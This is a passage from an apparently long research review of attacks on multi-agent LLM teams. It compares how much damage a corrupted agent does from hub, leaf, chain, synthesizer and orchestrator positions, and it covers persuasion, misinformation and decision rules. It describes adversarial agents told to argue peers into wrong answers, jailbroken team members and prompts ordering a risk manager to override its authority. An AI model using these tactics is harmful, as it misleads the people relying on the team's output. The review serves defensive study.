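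The attacker received a random wrong answer and instructions to defend it as its own view, win over most of its peers and argue harder whenever they resisted. The success rate is the proportion of honest agents that were right at the start and wrong after the last round, counting only questions that all of them ended up answering correctly when there was no attacker.

On average, the attack succeeded 65% of the time from the hub, 33% in the complete network and 24% from a leaf. The table averages the published results for each model over both sets of questions and four versions of the honest agents' prompts.

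| Model | Hub | Complete network | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 66% | 43% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82% | 67% | 59% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68% | 20% | 17% |
| GPT-5 mini | 65% | 9% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 9% | 8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 33% | 24% | 13% |

The hub was the most damaging position to corrupt for every model, and in 47 of the 48 combinations of model, question set and prompt. The order of the other two positions is less certain. Teams with a corrupted member in a complete network did worse than teams with a corrupted leaf in 37 combinations, better in eight and equally well in three.

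The hub's advantage also varies widely between models. For GPT-5 mini, moving the attacker from the complete network to the hub raised the attacker's success rate about sevenfold. For Ministral, the smallest model, the rate was already 67% in the complete network and rose by less than a quarter at the hub.

The honest agents' prompts account for some of the damage. Two of the four prompt versions told the agents to be extremely agreeable and to move most of their belief toward any peer that gave a reason. The other two told them to update only if a peer exposed a real problem in their reasoning. The hub attack succeeded 80% of the time against the agreeable agents and 51% against the more independent ones. The rates were 38% and 27% in the complete network, and 31% and 17% for a leaf. The ranking is the same under both kinds of prompt, but the hub's overall rate of 65% is not an estimate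 for agents with ordinary instructions.

Abedini and colleagues also varied the team size from four to eight agents. Larger teams generally resisted better, but the benefit was smallest when the attacker held the hub, as the formula predicts.

### The two sets of numbers look alike by coincidence

The worked example gave shares of 0.58, 0.31 and 0.23, close to the attacks' success rates of 65%, 33% and 24%. The match depends on the example's peer pull of 0.5, which is an illustrative value, not an estimate from the experiment. With a peer pull of 0.2 the shares would be 0.33, 0.21 and 0.18, and with 0.8 they would be 0.83, 0.54 and 0.40. The match is therefore not a precise confirmation, even though Abedini and colleagues call both quantities an attack success rate.

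The shares also include the attacker, while the success rate covers only honest agents. The comparable shares are therefore 0.50, 0.17 and 0.075, which are much less similar.

More importantly, a share measures how far beliefs move, but an attack succeeds only when it changes an answer. An honest agent with a belief of 0.17 in the wrong answer and 0.83 in the right one still answers correctly. If all honest agents began certain of the right answer and had a peer pull of 0.5, neither the attack in the complete network nor the attack from a leaf would change any answers. An attack from the hub would make the leaves exactly undecided.

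Under the formula, honest agents would switch only if the peer pull exceeded 0.50 with the attacker at the hub, 0.83 in the complete network and about 0.9 with the attacker at a leaf. Since identical agents would all switch at nearly the same point, the intermediate success rates in the experiment must come from differences between questions, agents and runs. The formula does predict the order of the three positions, and the average results match that order.

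### How closely the formula follows real beliefs

A better test compares the formula with the probabilities that agents reported round by round. Abedini and colleagues measured the fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a formula that predicts no better than the average belief. R² ranged from 0.85 for Ministral to 0.98 for Gemini when they fitted all the rounds, and from 0.77 to 0.97 when they fitted only the rounds up to the seventh and predicted the last three.

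These good fits are easier to achieve than they seem. The researchers fitted the formula to each question separately, so the same model can have a different peer pull on every question. Beliefs also tend to settle early, and once they have, repeating the beliefs from round seven is nearly enough to predict the last three rounds. Comparing the formula with a forecast of no change would show how much it adds.

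One published example does not fit well with the idea of equal attention. A Gemini team had to choose a tool for sending a text message and checking the balance of a messaging account. All five honest agents chose "SMS_v2" at first. The attacker, at a leaf, argued that this obvious name was a trap and that "petFood" was the tool's internal name. The hub accepted this in the first round of discussion, the four honest leaves followed in the second, and the whole team agreed on "petFood" from then on.

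The hub's belief in "petFood" rose to 80% in a single step. If the hub and the honest leaves had started at around 10%, the hub would have had to put more than three quarters of its total weight on the attacker to fit the formula, even though four other leaves disagreed. The attacker's story probably worked because nobody could look up what either tool did.

### Real influence is neither linear nor fixed

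In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, each extra bit of disagreement moves an agent by the same amount. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, told agents what percentage of their peers disagreed with them and found that the agents changed their opinions at a threshold instead. Gemini 1.5 Flash kept its opinion until more than 70% disagreed and then usually flipped, while a dissenting minority was enough to change GPT-4o-mini's answer.

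The centre can matter even more when agents give in only after a certain share of their peers disagree with them. A leaf in a star has only one peer, the hub, so when the hub is corrupted, 100% of the leaf's peers disagree with it. In a complete network of six, the attacker is only 20% of an honest agent's peers. An agent with a 70% threshold would therefore give in to the corrupted hub but ignore the same attacker in the complete network.

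Some results from Abedini and colleagues look more like majority-following than averaging. According to the formula, more agreeable agents should be easier to mislead in every position. With GPT-5 mini, agreeable agents fared worse when the attacker was the hub, but in the complete network the attack succeeded against 2.5% of them, compared with 15.5% of the more independent agents. GPT-OSS-120B showed the same reversal. The agreeable agents' prompt told them to shift further when several peers agreed, and in a complete network the peers who agreed were the honest ones.

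De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured this kind of conformity in nine models, using groups in which each agent could see everyone's opinion. The chance that an agent chose the first of two opinions followed an S-shaped curve:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here m is the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 to 1, β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's own preference. When conformity is strong, a few extra dissenters have little effect on a nearly unanimous group but a large effect on an evenly split one.

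The damage can also outlast the attacker. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50, and the group kept the new opinion after those agents were removed. On another topic, a group went back to its old view even after exposure to 225 such agents. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, honest agents with any attachment to their priors always drift back once the attacker has gone, so the model can fail to predict lasting harm.

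Researchers also disagree about what keeps agents from fully adopting each other's opinions. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) assigned opinions on climate change, vaccines and gun control to networks of 30 agents. In their formula for how opinions change, the weight on an agent's own starting opinion never exceeded 0.04. Agents drifted toward an opinion that seemed to depend on the model and topic, and adding this drift to the formula cut one measure of error by up to 88%.

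The two findings may be compatible. Abedini and colleagues let honest agents form their own first answers, so an agent's prior would usually match its model's built-in leaning. Probine and colleagues assigned the starting opinions, so the two could differ. If the built-in leaning is what matters, honest agents are well protected on questions their model tends to get right and poorly protected when the model already favors the attacker's answer.

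Prompts also affect how well the Friedkin–Johnsen model fits. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* reports that groups of five agents largely followed the model, except when they ran on Mistral Large. But the prompt in that test invited the agents to take their initial beliefs into account.

The formula also assumes that agents pass on their beliefs accurately. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that each model distorts them differently. For example, the GPT models exaggerated opinions in both directions, while Llama shifted them all downward. This distortion matters most when the attacker is a leaf, because its claim reaches the other leaves only as the hub retells it.

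How readily a model follows its peers also depends on the situation. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents recommend songs while they could see how often earlier agents had recommended each one. More capable models generally followed the crowd less. When songs were ranked by popularity, Gemini 3 Flash's choices varied slightly less between parallel runs than people's had in a similar experiment. But it was also the model most easily misled by a corrupted hub, so resistance to popularity counts may not carry over to a persistent argument.

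Trust can change during a discussion too, as agents learn who is reliable, and Abedini and colleagues build a defense on this.

### Hubs in much larger networks

The advantage of a central position doesn't depend on the linear formula. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents playing a game in which two agents meet, each says one of two words, and both score if the words match. They used tables of how four language models choose a word after each possible sequence of recent results, instead of querying a model at every meeting.

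Once all the agents had settled on one word, the researchers replaced some of them with agents that always said the other word. They looked for the smallest proportion of replacements that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs.

| Where the committed agents sat | Network with large hubs | Network with few large hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected positions | 3% | 6% |
| Random positions | 16% | 13% |
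| Least-connected positions | 35% | 15% |

These are medians over the models and word pairs. The best-connected positions never required more committed agents than the others, in any condition.

Every agent in these networks had at least four neighbors, so no hub was anyone's only source. The hubs' advantage came from their many links, which also brought them into more meetings. Wide reach is therefore enough to make a position dangerous, even if the agent there, unlike the hub of a star, is not its neighbors' only source.

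The game also differs from a debate in that neither word is correct, so an agent has no evidence to fall back on and gains by matching its partners. In a population of 10,000, 3% is 300 committed agents, which is a very different attack from corrupting one.

### A hub is not an orchestrator

Abedini and colleagues suggest that star networks, which are common in orchestrator-led systems such as Magentic-One, have a smaller safety margin than complete or decentralized ones. Their experiment supports this for star networks of debating agents, but an orchestrator does a different job from a debater.

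A corrupted hub has to persuade the leaves, because the experiment counts their answers, but a corrupted orchestrator may not have to persuade anyone. It often writes the final answer itself, as the unaligned Synthesizer did in the team that Chen and colleagues tested. It can also choose which workers to consult and what to tell them. In the refund team, a corrupted supervisor could order the transaction agent to release the money, whatever the database and policy agents concluded. For an attack of this kind, the 65% could be too low.

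Workers may also have protection that the leaves lacked. The leaves had only their model's general knowledge to check the hub's argument against, while a database agent that has just opened an order has a good reason to reject a supervisor's false date. In the formula, this would mean a high γ and a low peer pull. The protection helps only if the team gives that agent some way to stop the refund.

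The 24% for a corrupted leaf does not measure how well an orchestrator can filter out a bad worker either. The honest hub in that test was an ordinary debater with no instructions to compare the leaves' answers or check their evidence, and in half of the runs its prompt included an instruction to be agreeable.

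## Which position in a chain or hierarchy does the most damage?

Chen and colleagues corrupted each position in turn in a chain and in a hierarchy. The first agent did the most damage in the chain, and the agent that combines the others' work did the most in the hierarchy.

Both teams have four agents running on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. In the chain, a Solver answers the request, a Verifier looks for errors, a Corrector repairs them and a Decider gives the final answer. In the hierarchy, three Analyzers work separately and a Synthesizer decides. The researchers replaced one agent at a time with a version of Qwen3-8B that seldom refuses harmful requests. They gave the team 159 harmful prompts from the HarmBench collection, and another model judged whether each final answer was harmful.

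| Team | Corrupted agent | Harmful answers (of 159) | Attack success rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | None | 28 | 17.6% | |
| | Solver (first) | 68 | 42.8% | +25.2 |
| | Verifier | 31 | 19.5% | +1.9 |
| | Corrector | 33 | 20.8% | +3.1 |
| | Decider (last) | 30 | 18.9% | +1.3 |
| | All four | 87 | 54.7% | +37.1 |
| Hierarchy | None | 31 | 19.5% | |
| | Analyzer 1 | 43 | 27.0% | +7.5 |
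| | Analyzer 2 | 36 | 22.6% | +3.1 |
| | Analyzer 3 | 41 | 25.8% | +6.3 |
| | Synthesizer | 84 | 52.8% | +33.3 |
| | All four | 116 | 73.0% | +53.5 |

The standard error of a rate p measured on n prompts is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rate near 20% and 159 prompts, that is about 3.2 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so a gap of less than about nine points could easily be chance. The Solver's gap from the clean team is about five standard errors and the Synthesizer's is more than six, but no other single position differs clearly from the clean team. Corrupting any one of the three Analyzers raised the rate, so a corrupted Analyzer probably does some harm, but we can't tell from the data which one does the most.

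This estimate is rough. Every setting used the same prompts, so comparing the results prompt by prompt could reveal smaller differences. But Chen and colleagues ran each setting only once, so they do not rank the remaining positions.

They did repeat the two most damaging cases in teams of other sizes. A corrupted Solver raised the attack success rate by 14 to 32 points in chains of two to seven agents, and a corrupted Synthesizer raised it by 23 to 28 points in hierarchies of three to eight. Among these chains, the increase was largest with seven agents, where six honest agents came after the Solver. With the smaller Qwen3-4B model, the increase in a four-agent chain was 35 points. These runs make it unlikely that the main results are flukes, but they cover only these two positions.

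The size of the effect depends on the test. On JailbreakBench, which measures whether the team complies with a request, not whether the answer is harmful, the hierarchy complied 89% of the time even with no corrupted member. Corrupting the Synthesizer did not change that rate. In the chain, corrupting the Solver raised the rate from 79% to 95%.

### Why three later agents stopped so little

An error that enters a chain early has to get past more agents. If the three agents after the Solver catch it with probabilities c₁, c₂ and c₃, independently of each other, the chance that it survives is

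(1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)(1 − c₃)

The first position was the most dangerous and the last the safest, the opposite of what would happen if each later agent caught half of the errors that reached it. In that case, one in eight of the Solver's errors would survive, one in four of the Verifier's and half of the Corrector's. All of the Decider's errors would survive because no agent checks its work.

The checks were much weaker than that. When all four agents were unaligned, the chain gave harmful answers to 54.7% of the prompts. With three honest agents after an unaligned Solver, the rate was still 42.8%, so the honest agents removed only about a fifth of the harmful answers. The agents also shared a model, so their checks were probably not independent. If each of three checks catches half of the errors but all three miss the same ones, half still get through.

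The agents' instructions probably explain much of this. The Verifier's prompt limits its job to finding errors. It has to check whether the answer addresses the question, whether the method, algebra, units and rounding are correct, and whether the answer has the required form. The prompt doesn't mention harmful content. A complete and accurate answer to a dangerous question passes all these checks, while a refusal arguably doesn't address the question. Chen and colleagues did not test a Verifier with instructions to look for harm, so this explanation is a guess.

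The later agents also seem to keep whatever kind of answer they receive. When the Solver was honest, corrupting both the Verifier and the Corrector raised the rate only to 22.0%, and corrupting the Verifier and the Decider raised it to 25.2%. It reached 40.9% only when all three later agents were unaligned. An honest Solver usually refuses, and an unaligned agent told to repair or finalize that refusal may leave it unchanged.

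Chen and colleagues removed the model's tendency to refuse but gave it no harmful goal, which may explain the Decider's low figure. A Decider instructed to sabotage the team could ignore the earlier work and write anything. The experiment shows that a permissive last agent did little harm in this chain, but it doesn't show that the last position is safe.

### Access to the original problem

A later agent can correct an early mistake more easily if it can redo the work. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a chain that solves arithmetic word problems. Its four agents in turn extract the facts, set up the calculation, carry it out and format the answer. The researchers inserted a false step and a wrong answer into the first agent's output, and varied how many of the later agents could read the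 original problem.

The table gives accuracy with the fault as a percentage of accuracy without it, for 120 problems.

| Model | Later agents see only the previous message | Later agents also see the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 37% | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 71% |
| Phi-4 | 23% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 96% |

The Llama row provides little evidence about recovery, because the chain solved only 20% of the problems without any fault and the fault caused no detectable drop. For the other three models, access to the problem clearly reduced the damage. Replacing the words of the problem with blanks removed most of the benefit, so the longer prompt was not the cause.

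Even when agents could read the problem and start again, a message containing a false step was sometimes worse than an uninformative one. Replacing the faulty message with an uninformative one raised accuracy by 21 points with Phi-4 and 12.5 points with Llama, but made no clear difference with the two Qwen models.

Bu and colleagues conclude that the ability to rebuild the work from the original problem determines how much damage an early fault does. This does not fully explain the chain that Chen and colleagues tested, where every agent received the harmful request and still passed the Solver's answer along. Access to the problem helps when an agent is looking for the kind of fault that occurred. An agent checking arithmetic may find a wrong total, but it has no particular reason to object to an accurate answer to a harmful request.

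Neither experiment shows that early errors are worse in general. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) reports the reverse inside a single model's reasoning. When the researchers changed a number in the second step of an arithmetic solution, accuracy fell by 14.6%, but when they changed one in the fourth and last step, it fell by 51.7%. This is consistent with later steps catching some earlier errors, since no step follows the last one to catch a mistake there. A chain of agents could behave the same way if its later members check the earlier work, though the experiment involved a model continuing its own reasoning, not several agents.

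### Why the Synthesizer did more harm than the Decider

The Synthesizer raised the attack success rate by 33 points and the Decider by about one. Both write their team's final answer, so control over that answer cannot by itself explain the difference. What they read may also matter. The Decider reads a single line of work that began with the Solver, usually with a refusal. The Synthesizer reads three separate analyses, and if even one contains harmful material, an unaligned Synthesizer can use it, whereas an honest one might have rejected it. Chen and colleagues did not publish the messages needed to check this explanation.

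The last position can do by far the most damage when the attacker tells that agent what to decide. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) tests attacks on a team of trading agents in which a Risk Manager makes the final decision. Corrupting the Risk Manager's prompt produced the attacker's chosen trade on 98.9% of the days tested when that trade was a buy and 95.5% when it was a sell. The four attacks on other roles succeeded between 13.8% and 53.3% of the time.

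These figures do not isolate the effect of position because each role faced a different attack. The attack on the Risk Manager combined direct access to its prompt with an explicit order to override its normal authority. The paper warns against ranking the roles by these results, and it found no steady rise or fall in attack success along the sequence of agents. The attack on the Trader had a low success rate, possibly because an honest Risk Manager came after the Trader and could reject its proposals.

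An agent in the middle can also matter more than its position suggests, as the risk assessor did in the finance team that Rahman and colleagues tested. They expect the same of agents that judge compliance or trustworthiness. If the supervisor in the refund team always follows the policy agent's report, a false report could do as much harm as a false decision by the supervisor.

### Corrupting the agent that hands out the work

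Huang and colleagues compared a corrupted worker with a corrupted agent that instructs the worker. These are the GPT-3.5 scores on the 164 programming problems.

| System | No corruption | Corrupted worker | Corrupted agent giving instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 50.0 | 26.8 (coder) | 22.0 (product manager) |
| Camel | 62.2 | 29.3 (Assistant) | 25.3 (User) |

Corrupting the instructions did more damage in both systems. Huang and colleagues argue that an agent whose role is to follow instructions struggles to recognize harmful ones. A tester can check a program against its requirements, but if those are wrong, the program can pass and still solve the wrong problem.

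The evidence is weak, however. The gaps of 4.8 and 4.0 points amount to about eight and seven problems, and each is smaller than or roughly equal to its standard error of about five points. Huang and colleagues describe the comparison as a test of AutoTransform, which rewrites an agent's prompt, but both worker scores are identical to those from AutoInject, which puts errors into messages. If they reused those scores, the comparison mixes two kinds of corruption.

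MetaGPT's product manager is also the first agent in a chain, so its result could reflect its authority, its early position or both.

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of introducing an error at different positions in teams with a real coordinator. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into one agent's instructions and measured the share of agents that adopted it. The teams ran in two software frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI.

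| Framework | False notice given to the coordinator | False notice given to a worker |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |

The direction matches the hub and leaf results among debating agents, but the outcome here is the spread of a claim, not a wrong final answer. The worker figures are also surprisingly low, since a single worker that repeats the notice makes up 25% of a team of four. Either the corrupted workers often failed to repeat it, perhaps because the coordinator never called on them, or the published rate does not count them in the usual way. If the coordinator left them idle, the result shows that an unused worker can't do much harm, which is less reassuring than evidence that the coordinator reads false reports and rejects them.

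Xie and colleagues corrupted only the first agent in the chains, so they did not compare positions within a chain. The notice reached every agent in MetaGPT and 89% of those in a LangChain pipeline, even though both ended with a reviewer.

They also tested a single false message disguised as company policy or a security warning. The error reached the final product in 98% to 100% of runs with LangGraph and in 32% to 52% with CrewAI. Both arrange agents in a star around a coordinator, so the way the software passes messages and assigns work can matter a great deal even when the position and the topology have the same name.

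### Few tests corrupt an orchestrator that has tools

None of these tests fully covers an orchestrator that delegates real work and can therefore leave out part of the task or skip a check. Bappy and colleagues describe such an attack on a simulated pipeline, in which a poisoned plan causes fewer agents to run. Any check that the plan removes has no chance of catching the error.

Most security tests of tool-using teams corrupt a member below the orchestrator. *Kaer* (2026), for example, replaces Magentic-One's file-reading agent with a malicious one that tries to make the honest orchestrator change its plan. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) argues that a corrupted worker has limited influence because only the orchestrator has a complete view of the system. The same reasoning suggests that a corrupted orchestrator would do more damage, but not how much more.

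*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) considers an agent between the two, which receives a task and delegates parts of it to others. A corrupted agent in this position knows the user's original request and any results that came with the task. It can send false messages, drop the task or delay it. It can also persuade an honest agent to carry out a harmful action, so that the records attribute it to the wrong agent.

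Yang and colleagues note in their survey that many studies keep the members, topology and roles fixed. The missing experiment would give the same harmful goal first to the orchestrator and then to each worker in one team with tools, and count the harmful actions the team carried out. A corrupted orchestrator is probably worse than a corrupted worker, but without this experiment there is no reliable estimate of how much worse.

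### A few channels account for most successful attacks

Li and colleagues measured the damage done through each channel separately. In their customer-service team, the most damaging 20% of channels accounted for 59% of successful attacks.

Some of this concentration is probably chance. The researchers identified the most damaging channels from the same results they used to count the damage, and they had only 20 customer-service tasks. With so few tasks, some channels will look especially dangerous even if all are equally dangerous.

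A better test is to pick the important channels before looking at any attacks. Li and colleagues did this with a score based on the team's layout and its behavior in normal runs. They calculated the score on one set of tasks and tested it on another. The table gives the share of successful attacks that began in the selected channels.

| How the channels were chosen | 10% of channels | 20% of channels |
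|---|---|---|
| At random | 15.5% | 22.0% |
| From the layout alone | 16.9% | 24.9% |
| From the layout and normal runs | 33.9% | 42.9% |

The concentration is therefore real, though 59% may be an overestimate. Random choice exceeds the nominal share because the teams are small, so 10% of a chain's four channels has to be rounded up to one.

The team's layout alone was hardly better than random choice for identifying the channels that matter most. The layout measures included how many of the shortest routes use a channel and whether a message has another way through. Most of the improvement came from two experiments on the uncorrupted team. In one, the researchers removed a channel and measured the fall in accuracy. In the other, they kept the channel but replaced its messages with empty filler. The channels that matter most are those whose content the team needs, and a diagram of the team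 doesn't show which ones they are.

No position is always the most damaging, partly because a corrupted agent in a given position does much less damage if another agent has access to the same information.

### Consequence is not the same as exposure

False content can do a lot of damage in a channel that is hard for an attacker to reach. Li and colleagues call this damage the channel's criticality, and an attacker's ability to put false content there its exposure. They group the customer-service channels by the agent that sends the message.

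| Sender | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|
| Customer-facing agent | To write to the company as a customer |
| Database agent | To change records that users can edit |
| Policy agent | To change the company's reference documents |
| Supervisor, manager or transaction agent | To corrupt an internal agent or intercept its messages |

Tampering with internal channels usually did the most damage, succeeding about 70% of the time in the ring. Tampering with messages from the customer-facing and database agents succeeded between 5% and 18% of the time, and the database agent's messages were the more dangerous. Li and colleagues say this is because the other agents treat a database report as fact but are more skeptical of what a customer writes.

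To decide which position to protect first, a developer needs to know both how likely an attacker is to reach each position and how often the resulting attack succeeds. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of reaching the supervisor's messages and a 10% chance of altering a database record (both invented figures), and that the resulting attacks succeed 70% and 15% of the time. The overall risk is 0.7% for the supervisor (0.01 × 0.70) and 1.5% for the database agent (0.10 × 0.15), so the database agent is the greater risk even though it is the less damaging position. The order could easily reverse if the developer is more worried about a supplier providing a faulty supervisor.

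An agent that no outsider can contact may still be exposed through other agents on its team. In *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025) show that harmful content picked up by an agent that reads outside material can pass through honest agents to one that can change files. How exposed the refund team's transaction agent is therefore depends on every agent whose messages can reach it, directly or through other agents.

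## How well do groups of equals resist a corrupted peer?

A group of equals that decides by majority vote can withstand one corrupted member as long as most of the honest members keep their right answers. But discussion can change those answers, and in a flat team the corrupted member takes part on the same terms as everyone else.

Adding channels to a team of equals gives each honest agent more honest opinions to weigh against a false one, but it also lets the corrupted agent argue with more colleagues directly. The earlier experiments on dense networks had conflicting results. In the averaging formula that Abedini and colleagues tested, one attacker's influence on a complete network shrinks as the team grows. The outcome also depends heavily on the decision rule, which is how the group combines its members' answers into one.

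### One discussion, three decision rules

Suppose five peers discuss a yes-or-no question. Four are honest and start with the right answer. The fifth is corrupted and never changes its mind, and it independently persuades each of the others with the same probability. The group can take a majority vote, adopt the answer of a randomly chosen last speaker, or wait until all the honest agents agree. The table gives the chance of failure under each rule.

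| Chance of persuading each honest agent | Majority is wrong | Last speaker is wrong | Honest agents don't all give the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 28% | 34% |
| 20% | 18% | 36% | 59% |
| 40% | 52% | 52% | 87% |
| 60% | 82% | 68% | 97% |

Voting is by far the safest rule when persuasion is rare, because the attacker must persuade two honest agents. When the chance of persuasion is above about 40%, voting is worse than following the last speaker, who may be an honest agent that held out. Waiting for agreement fails most often, but when persuasion is rare the usual failure is deadlock. At a 20% chance of persuasion, all four honest agents adopt the wrong answer less than 0.2% of the time.

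### One persuasive debater among three

*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of this kind. Three agents each answered multiple-choice questions alone, revised their answers twice after reading each other's, and then took a majority vote. One of them had instructions to defend a given wrong answer and persuade the others. The test used 100 questions from each of four collections, which covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law.

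The accuracy of the vote was between 10% and almost 40% lower than in debates among honest agents. Part of that loss would occur without any persuasion, because one of the three votes is always wrong. To isolate the effect of the discussion, the table compares the vote on the agents' first, independent answers with the final vote. It shows the change in percentage points, averaged over the four collections.

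| Model | Accuracy of the vote | Share of peers agreeing with the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −24 | +36 |
| Llama 3 8B | −19 | +39 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −13 | +24 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −11 | +19 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | −8 |

With the four weaker models, the group would have done better to vote without discussion, but GPT-4o agents moved away from the adversary's position. In the published transcript, the adversary runs on the same model as its peers. If that was true throughout, a small loss can mean either that the model resists persuasion or that it argues badly for false claims.

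Longer debates did not help. Amayuelas and colleagues tried up to nine rounds on the questions about misconceptions, and agents that had adopted the wrong answer did not switch back. Larger teams, with up to six agents, were more accurate overall, as expected when a single bad vote counts for less, but their accuracy fell from round to round at a similar rate.

The attacker could also draft several arguments and send the one that a second model rated most convincing. On the misconception questions, this raised GPT-3.5's loss from 25.6 to 32.4 points and turned GPT-4o's gain of 2.6 points into a loss of 5. The change for GPT-4o is small for a set of 100 questions.

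*When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026) reports that one persuasive agent lowers a group's accuracy by 10–40% and raises agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. It also finds that adding agents or rounds does not reliably protect the group. Its range of accuracy losses, conclusions and methods of strengthening the arguments are so close to those reported in 2024 that it is weak evidence about whether better models are harder to persuade.

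An honest agent that is stubborn and wrong puts the same pressure on its peers as a corrupted one. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* describes debates among three honest models about photographs of plants. Grok-4.20 changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases and was among the least accurate of the three, yet Qwen-VL cited Grok's reasoning 324 times when changing a verdict.

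### When a peer honestly believes something false

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studied groups in which no agent intended to deceive the others. Three agents followed the same debate instructions, but some first read a short false passage that pointed to a wrong answer. The questions tested commonsense, moral judgment and factual knowledge, and the agents ran on Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B.

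The baseline for each debate was a majority vote among three agents that had read the same material but never communicated. This separates the benefit of discussion from the benefit of having three votes.

| Misinformed agents | Debate compared with voting without discussion |
|---|---|
| None of three | No detectable difference in 16 of 18 comparisons |
| One of three | Never significantly better, and 7 to 12 points worse on moral questions when the debaters voted |
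| Two or three of three | Up to 24 points better when the debaters voted, and up to 29 when the last speaker decided |

With one misinformed agent, the two others usually outvote it, so discussion mainly gives it a chance to persuade one of them. When most of the agents have read the falsehood, a plain vote tends to be wrong, and discussion gives them a chance to notice the error. The gains in the last row come from GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS. Llama-3.3 improved only on some tasks, and on the commonsense questions it did worse with discussion even when all three agents were misinformed. Even after discussion, three misinformed agents still scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had read nothing false.

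The misinformed agents were no more persuasive than uninformed ones. When agents disagreed with a peer in the first exchange, they adopted its answer less often if it was misinformed than if it was uninformed. Later there was no difference. But misinformed agents had many more opportunities to change a peer's mind, because they disagreed with a given peer in 50–93% of cases, compared with 7–39% for uninformed agents.

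True information spread better than false information on the commonsense questions. Giving one agent a passage that supported the right answer produced 48–81% of the improvement that came from giving it to all three, while giving one agent a false passage did 25–28% of the damage of giving false passages to all three. On factual questions the gap was smaller, and with GLM-4.7 it disappeared.

Becker and colleagues used only passages that two model judges had confirmed as misleading. On the commonsense and moral questions, these passages did three to seven times as much harm to a single agent as unconfirmed ones, so the losses are larger than ordinary misinformation would cause. Unlike the adversary in the 2024 experiment, the misinformed agents could change their minds, but in teams of five, only 10–36% of those that started with a wrong answer ended with the right one.

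### Who speaks last, and who speaks first

The agents in these debates spoke in a fixed order, and "consensus" meant the last speaker's final answer. The misinformed agent's answer replaced its colleagues' answers in 24–62% of cases when that agent spoke last, compared with 0–17% when it spoke first.

With one misinformed agent in three, voting was 6 to 13 points more accurate for every model on the moral questions than following the last speaker. With three misinformed agents, following the last speaker was about as accurate as voting or up to 9 points more accurate. Becker and colleagues recommend voting when a minority is likely to be misinformed and consensus when a majority is.

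Their own test with five agents supports this only in part. On the commonsense questions, following the last speaker was at least as accurate as voting in all but two configurations, including most of those with a misinformed minority. For GLM-4.7, this was largely because the software could not read some final answers and those votes were lost, so the comparison partly measures formatting.

Speaking first mattered more in an experiment where one agent made the decision after hearing the others. In *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* (Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues, 2026), a leader calculated the pressure loss in a water pipe with the help of advisors. A misleading advisor insisted on a wrong friction formula. The leader accepted the wrong answer in none of 30 runs when a helpful advisor spoke first, and in 30% of runs when the misleading advisor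 did.

These results are consistent with each other if the position closest to the decision matters most. Under a last-speaker rule, the agent that speaks last makes the decision. In a team with a leader, the first advice may shape the leader's calculation before anyone contradicts it. The engineering teams had a leader, so they are only indirect evidence about equals, and most of them ran on GPT-4o mini. With a single misleading advisor, GPT-4o and o3-mini leaders never accepted the wrong formula.

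### As the number of corrupted peers grows

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents that had to schedule meetings. Several corrupted agents kept repeating the same false claim about one colleague, for example that a trip made the colleague unavailable all week. The agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini and communicated over six kinds of network: complete, star, line and three random types.

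In most of the networks, the other agents' belief in the claim grew roughly in line with the number of agents repeating it. The team's overall score fell less. It adds up all the agents' rewards from scheduling, so a false claim about one person's week probably leaves many of the other meetings unaffected.

When each corrupted agent instead lied about a different colleague, the lies spread less but lowered the team's score more. An experiment that counted only how many agents believed a falsehood would therefore wrongly rank this attack as the less harmful one for the schedule.

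The agents did not vote in this task. If they had voted on whether the colleague was free, a steady rise in the number who believed the claim would probably have had little effect until it reached about half of them, and would then have reversed the decision.

### Enough links to check, few enough to contain an error

In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) used two conditions to calculate how many neighbors an agent should have if it needs their opinions but might also adopt their mistakes.

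An agent can take the majority of its own answer and its neighbors' answers. If those answers are independent and each is right 65% of the time, the agent needs at least 16 neighbors for the majority to be right 90% of the time.

The second condition treats a false claim like an infection. At the start of an outbreak, each agent that repeats the claim causes on average R others to repeat it:

R = q × τ × k

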